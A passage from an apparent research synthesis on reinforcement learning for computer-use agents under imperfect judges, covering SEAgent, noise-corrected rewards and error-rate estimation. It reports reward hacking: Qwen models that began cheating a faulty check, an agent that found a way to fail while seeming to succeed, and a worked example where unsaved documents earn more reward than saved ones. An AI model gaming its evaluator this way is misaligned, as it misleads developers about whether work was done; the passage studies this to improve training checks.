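Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most involved mathematics, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve under rewards that should teach them nothing. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The theory predicts no systematic gain from random rewards, since their $J$ is 0. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under such rewards.

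Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. If a model already knows many of the answers, almost any kind of training may bring them out, so an experiment will overstate how many errors the model can tolerate. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

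Qwen models may also be unusually quick to exploit a faulty check. Both models that began cheating after seeing a few examples were from this family, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all. A developer using a different model therefore can't assume the same balance between random and systematic errors.

There is even less evidence about agents that act over many steps. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measured how errors in judging such agents affect their training. The terminal-agent experiments come closest, but they changed other things along with the quality of the checks. A judge of a long attempt usually sees only part of what happened, so the agent has more ways to fail while appearing to succeed than it has in a short Python program. OpenWebRL's agent found one of these ways when it trained with an unsuitable judge.

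## Desktop agents trained with a correction for the judge's errors

Desktop software rarely records whether users got what they wanted. A slide saves normally even if it has the wrong picture on it. The developers of the OSWorld benchmark wrote programs to check whether its tasks were completed, but an agent that practises on thousands of new tasks needs another way to judge success. Two projects used vision-language models as judges to train versions of UI-TARS, an open model that works from screenshots. One project focused on building a better judge, while the other used a poor judge and adjusted the rewards for its error rates.

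### Learning a program by writing its manual

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to learn unfamiliar software without human demonstrations. They used five programs: VS Code (a code editor), GIMP (an image editor), VLC (a media player), and LibreOffice Writer and Impress (for documents and slides). The instructor was a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which worked only from the judge's written descriptions of the screen.

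1. **Describe.** The judge lists the buttons and menus on the opening screen. From this list, the instructor writes a first manual and some basic tasks, such as "Add a rectangle".
2. **Attempt.** The agent tries each task.
3. **Judge.** The judge gives its verdict and describes what changed on the screen. When the agent adds a rectangle, for instance, a panel appears with settings for colour and transparency.
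4. **Update.** The instructor adds the new settings to the manual and writes harder tasks, such as drawing a green rectangle with 50% transparency.
5. **Train.** The agent learns from the judged attempts and then starts on the new tasks.

The manual helped most with unfamiliar software. Sun, Liu and colleagues compared it with NNetNav's method, in which a model writes the instruction after the agent has acted. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as instructor, success rates in VS Code were similar, at 42.3% with the manual and 43.6% with NNetNav's method. In the astronomy program Celestia, the success rate was 12.1% with the manual but 5.1% with NNetNav's method, because that method kept producing similar tasks. *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a model evaluates the agent after each round and a generator writes new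 tasks based on that evaluation.

### A judge that reads every screenshot

A final screen with the message "Your flight ticket has been successfully booked" doesn't show whether the agent chose the right date. SEAgent's judge therefore receives all the screenshots from an attempt. This only helps if the model can handle them, as its precision on OSWorld attempts shows:

| Judge | Final screenshot only | All screenshots |
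| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained as a judge | | 73.9% |

To train the judge, the researchers had GPT-4o assess attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. They kept 860 assessments whose verdicts matched those of OSWorld's hand-written checking programs, and added 1,000 descriptions of how the screen changed after an action. The checking programs therefore influenced the judge's training, although the agent practised without them. They checked only the final verdict, so GPT-4o's assessments of which step went wrong entered the training data unverified.

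On office and professional software, the judge's precision was 69.3%, and 18% of the attempts it rejected were successes, so more than 18% of all the attempts in this test must have succeeded. UI-TARS initially succeeded only 11.3% of the time on the five programs, so the judge's precision on UI-TARS's own attempts at such tasks was probably lower. In the first round, the judge accepted 70% of the 751 attempts. Those tasks were much simpler than OSWorld's, but it is unknown how many of the accepted attempts succeeded.

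### How good and bad steps enter training

The judge also reports wasted steps and the first error, which determine what the agent learns from each attempt:

- If the attempt succeeded without wasted steps, every action counts as good.
- If it succeeded with wasted steps, only the actions before the first wasted one count as good.
- If it failed, the actions before the first error count as good and the error counts as bad. Training ignores everything after it.

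An agent that opens the wrong menu at step 4 and finishes the task at step 9 thus contributes only its first three actions to the data. This excludes the detour, but it also excludes the steps that completed the task.

For each good action, the agent proposes eight actions for the same screen and trains on them with GRPO. A proposal earns 1 point if it is the same kind of action as the recorded one, and up to 1 more for similarity, such as how close a click is to the original. The agent doesn't carry out the proposals, so an equally good click on a different button earns little for similarity. Although it uses GRPO, this training is closer to imitation with partial credit than to trial and error.

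A second term in the loss, with a weight of 0.2, is meant to make bad actions less probable. As printed, the formula would make them more probable, so it may contain a sign error. The table shows success rates in VS Code with different judges and kinds of training.

| Judge | Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| | None | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B without judge training | Imitation of good actions | 10.1% |
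| Qwen2.5-VL-72B without judge training | GRPO on good actions | 11.6% |
| SEAgent's judge | Imitation of good actions | 23.2% |
| SEAgent's judge | Imitation, with the penalty for bad actions | 30.4% |
| SEAgent's judge | GRPO on good actions | 34.8% |
| SEAgent's judge | GRPO, with the penalty for bad actions | 37.7% |

These percentages fit 23 tasks with three attempts each, so the penalty's last gain, from 34.8% to 37.7%, is only two more successes. The choice of judge made a much larger difference. With GRPO on good actions, the agent succeeded in 24 of 69 attempts under SEAgent's judge and in 8 under the larger model without judge training. In the PAE study, a step judge made the agent worse. SEAgent's judge may do better because it reads the whole attempt before labeling any step, so its label for a doubtful click can take into account what happened afterward.

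### What SEAgent gained

OSWorld's programs checked the final results, so these scores don't depend on the training judge. They are averages over the five programs.

| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| UI-TARS 7B before practice | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.7% |
| UI-TARS trained with DigiRL or WebRL | 21.8% each |
| Five SEAgent specialists, one per program | 32.2% |
| One SEAgent agent, trained on all programs from the start | 30.6% |
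| One agent that copied the specialists' successes | 27.9% |
| The same agent after further practice | 34.5% |
| People | 74.5% |

DigiRL and WebRL, two earlier reinforcement learning methods, received verdicts on whole attempts from the same judge. The step labels therefore probably explain much of SEAgent's lead over them, although the algorithms also differ in other ways.

A newer agent, UI-TARS-1.5, gained less on OSWorld, where its average over three programs rose from 34.6% to 38.8%. Its average over four scientific programs rose from 7.2% to 16.7%. Sun, Liu and colleagues suspect that the newer agent's original training had already targeted OSWorld, leaving less to learn there. All the tasks would take a human expert fewer than 20 steps.

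### Turning a verdict into an unbiased reward

*Are We Done Yet?* (2025) describes a simpler judge that receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. In tests on macOS programs, it was right at most 73% of the time. In 2026, the same researchers used verdicts of this kind to train UI-TARS on macOS, Windows and Linux with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated each verdict as a noisy measurement of the true result.

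Let $r$ be the true result of an attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\tilde r$ the judge's verdict. With a false positive rate $f$ and a false negative rate $m$, the average verdict is $f$ for a failure and $1-m$ for a success, or

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = f + (1-f-m)\,r.$$

The factor $1-f-m$ is Youden's index, $J$. Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $J$ gives the corrected reward:

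$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{1-f-m}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r] = r.$$

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, so $J$ is 0.7. An accepted attempt gets a reward of $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$, and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$. A real success then gets $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$ on average, and a real failure gets $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel out over many attempts.

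This takes more attempts when the judge is worse. The variance of the corrected reward is $m(1-m)/J^2$ for a success and $f(1-f)/J^2$ for a failure, so it grows without limit as $J$ approaches zero. The middle row of the table uses the desktop judge's error rates on Linux.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Standard deviation for a failure |
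| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| 25.4% | 52.0% | 0.23 | 3.30 | −1.12 | 1.93 |
| 45% | 50% | 0.05 | 11.00 | −9.00 | 9.95 |

To average out the noise in its rewards for failures, the Linux agent would need about 20 times as many attempts as an agent with the judge in the first row. When $J = 0$, the verdicts contain no information about success, and the formula divides by zero.

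### How many labels the correction needs

The researchers estimated the two error rates on a separate set of attempts with known results and kept them fixed during training. In the Linux results, 52% of the attempts were real successes, whereas UI-TARS succeeded 28.3% of the time on OSWorld before practice. At that lower success rate, with the same error rates, only 43% of the attempts the judge accepted would be real successes.

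El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the same correction to mathematics and programming. They prove that the estimate of $J$ is within a fraction $\delta$ of the true value, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$, if the developer has labelled

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\log\frac{4}{\eta}$$

real successes and as many real failures. For an error of at most 20% with 95% confidence, this is about 450 of each when $J$ is 0.7, but 4,300 of each for the Linux judge. Fewer would often be enough, since the formula covers the worst case.

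The labelled failures should also resemble the ones the agent will produce. El Mansouri and colleagues created their failures by changing numbers in correct answers and adding bugs to working programs. These may be easier or harder for a judge to detect than a model's own mistakes.

### Did the correction help?

In the desktop experiment, the researchers trained one agent for all three operating systems and a separate agent for each. The table shows success rates in per cent.

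| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| One agent, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 29.9 |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 31.5 |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 30.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 35.9 |

The correction's headline gain of 5.1 points over raw verdicts was for the separate agents, compared with 1.6 points for the single agent. Raw verdicts alone raised the average by 6.6 or 7.5 points, so most of the improvement came without the correction.

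The published scores have no error bars. On OSWorld, a 1.4-point difference would be about five of the 339 feasible tasks, which could easily be chance. Corrected rewards did better in all six comparisons, but the single agent's three scores come from the same pair of training runs, so at most four comparisons are separate. If the correction had no effect, corrected rewards would still do better in all four one time in 16. The correction may well have helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

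Caution is also warranted in theory because, with one fixed pair of error rates, the corrected reward and the raw verdicts give average policy gradients that point in the same direction. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, and dividing by a positive $J$ changes only its length.

The length can still matter if training penalises the agent for moving away from the original model, because the judge's errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty. Dividing by $J$ restores the balance, but a developer could instead weaken the penalty and increase the learning rate. Researchers comparing the correction with raw verdicts should try this before attributing any improvement to the correction.

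A correction can also rebalance training between groups of tasks if each group has its own error rates. For example, if the Linux judge has the lowest $J$, training a shared agent on raw verdicts would give Linux tasks too little weight. On this reasoning, the correction should have helped the shared agent more than the separate ones, but the opposite happened.

In GRPO, the correction cancels out because the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the judge's errors. With one judge, this raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 76.5% to 79.1%. They also tested the correction with the usual standard deviation. By their own algebra this should change nothing, but the score fell to 72.8%. They take the drop as evidence that both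 the correction and the new standard deviation are necessary. The drop looks more like chance variation between training runs, and it is larger than the gain from the full method.

### When one kind of failure always passes

The correction assumes that the judge's errors are random, an assumption that a judge with only the final screenshot can easily break.

Suppose an agent has to edit documents and save them. Out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed, and the judge accepts 24 of these. In another 10, the agent makes the right edits but never saves the file, and the judge accepts all 10 because the screen looks correct. The other 60 fail visibly, and the judge rejects them all. The judge has therefore accepted 10 of 70 failures ($f = 14.3\%$) and rejected 6 of 30 successes ($m = 20\%$), which gives $J = 0.657$.

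| Kind of attempt | Share accepted | Average corrected reward | Correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited and saved | 80% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Edited but not saved | 100% | 1.30 | 0 |
| Visible failure | 0% | −0.22 | 0 |

The corrected rewards average zero over all 70 failures, as they should in theory. But the agent gets a higher reward for leaving a file unsaved than for saving it. The correction can't reverse this, because a higher chance of acceptance always means a higher corrected reward. More precise estimates of the two rates wouldn't help, since the rates in this example are exact.

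Separate error rates for each program or type of task would help if the judge were worse at some of them than others. Here, the saved and unsaved files come from attempts at the same task, so they would get the same correction. To correct them differently, the developer would have to know which files were saved, and could then correct the verdicts directly.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a milder violation on mathematics problems. Its simulated checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training on the checker's raw verdicts lowered a model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with two kinds of correction raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is encouraging for judges that reject correct answers at uneven rates. But the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers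 in every format, so the model had no kind of wrong answer to learn that was more likely to be accepted.

### Measuring the rates again

Fixed rates also go out of date as the agent trains. Suppose that after some training the document agent saves its work in 50 attempts out of 100, leaves the file unsaved in 40 and fails visibly in 10. The judge treats each kind of attempt as before, so it accepts 80. With the old rates, the average corrected reward is $(0.8 - 0.143)/0.657 = 1$, as if every attempt had succeeded, although half failed. The false positive rate has risen from 14.3% to 80% because most of the remaining failures are unsaved files.

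Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training. A strict program checks each answer, and a small language model re-checks a random sample of the ones it rejects. If the program accepts 200 answers and rejects 800, and the model finds five correct answers in a sample of 80 rejected ones, then about 50 of the 800 were correct. The program has therefore rejected an estimated 50 of 250 correct answers, a false negative rate of 20%. A moving average smooths the estimate while still following changes in the agent. In tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with this correction gave an average score of 43.1%, compared with 41.1% without it.

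The calculation assumes that every accepted answer is correct. That is reasonable for a strict program, but not for a judge of screenshots, so a developer of desktop agents would have to re-check accepted attempts as well as rejected ones. Suppose a judge accepts 300 of 1,000 attempts, and people find 15 failures in a random sample of 60 accepted attempts and seven successes in a sample of 70 rejected ones. Scaled up, that is about 75 wrong acceptances among 705 failures, a false positive rate of about 11%, and about 70 wrong rejections among 295 successes, a false negative rate of about 24%.

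The people who check the judge's decisions need better evidence than the judge had. If they see only the final screenshot, they will also accept the unsaved documents, and the estimated false positive rate will stay low. If they open the files after the document agent's further training, they will find that the judge accepts 80% of successes and 80% of failures. $J$ is then zero and the correction can't be computed, so the developer has to stop training or find a judge that can check whether the file was saved.
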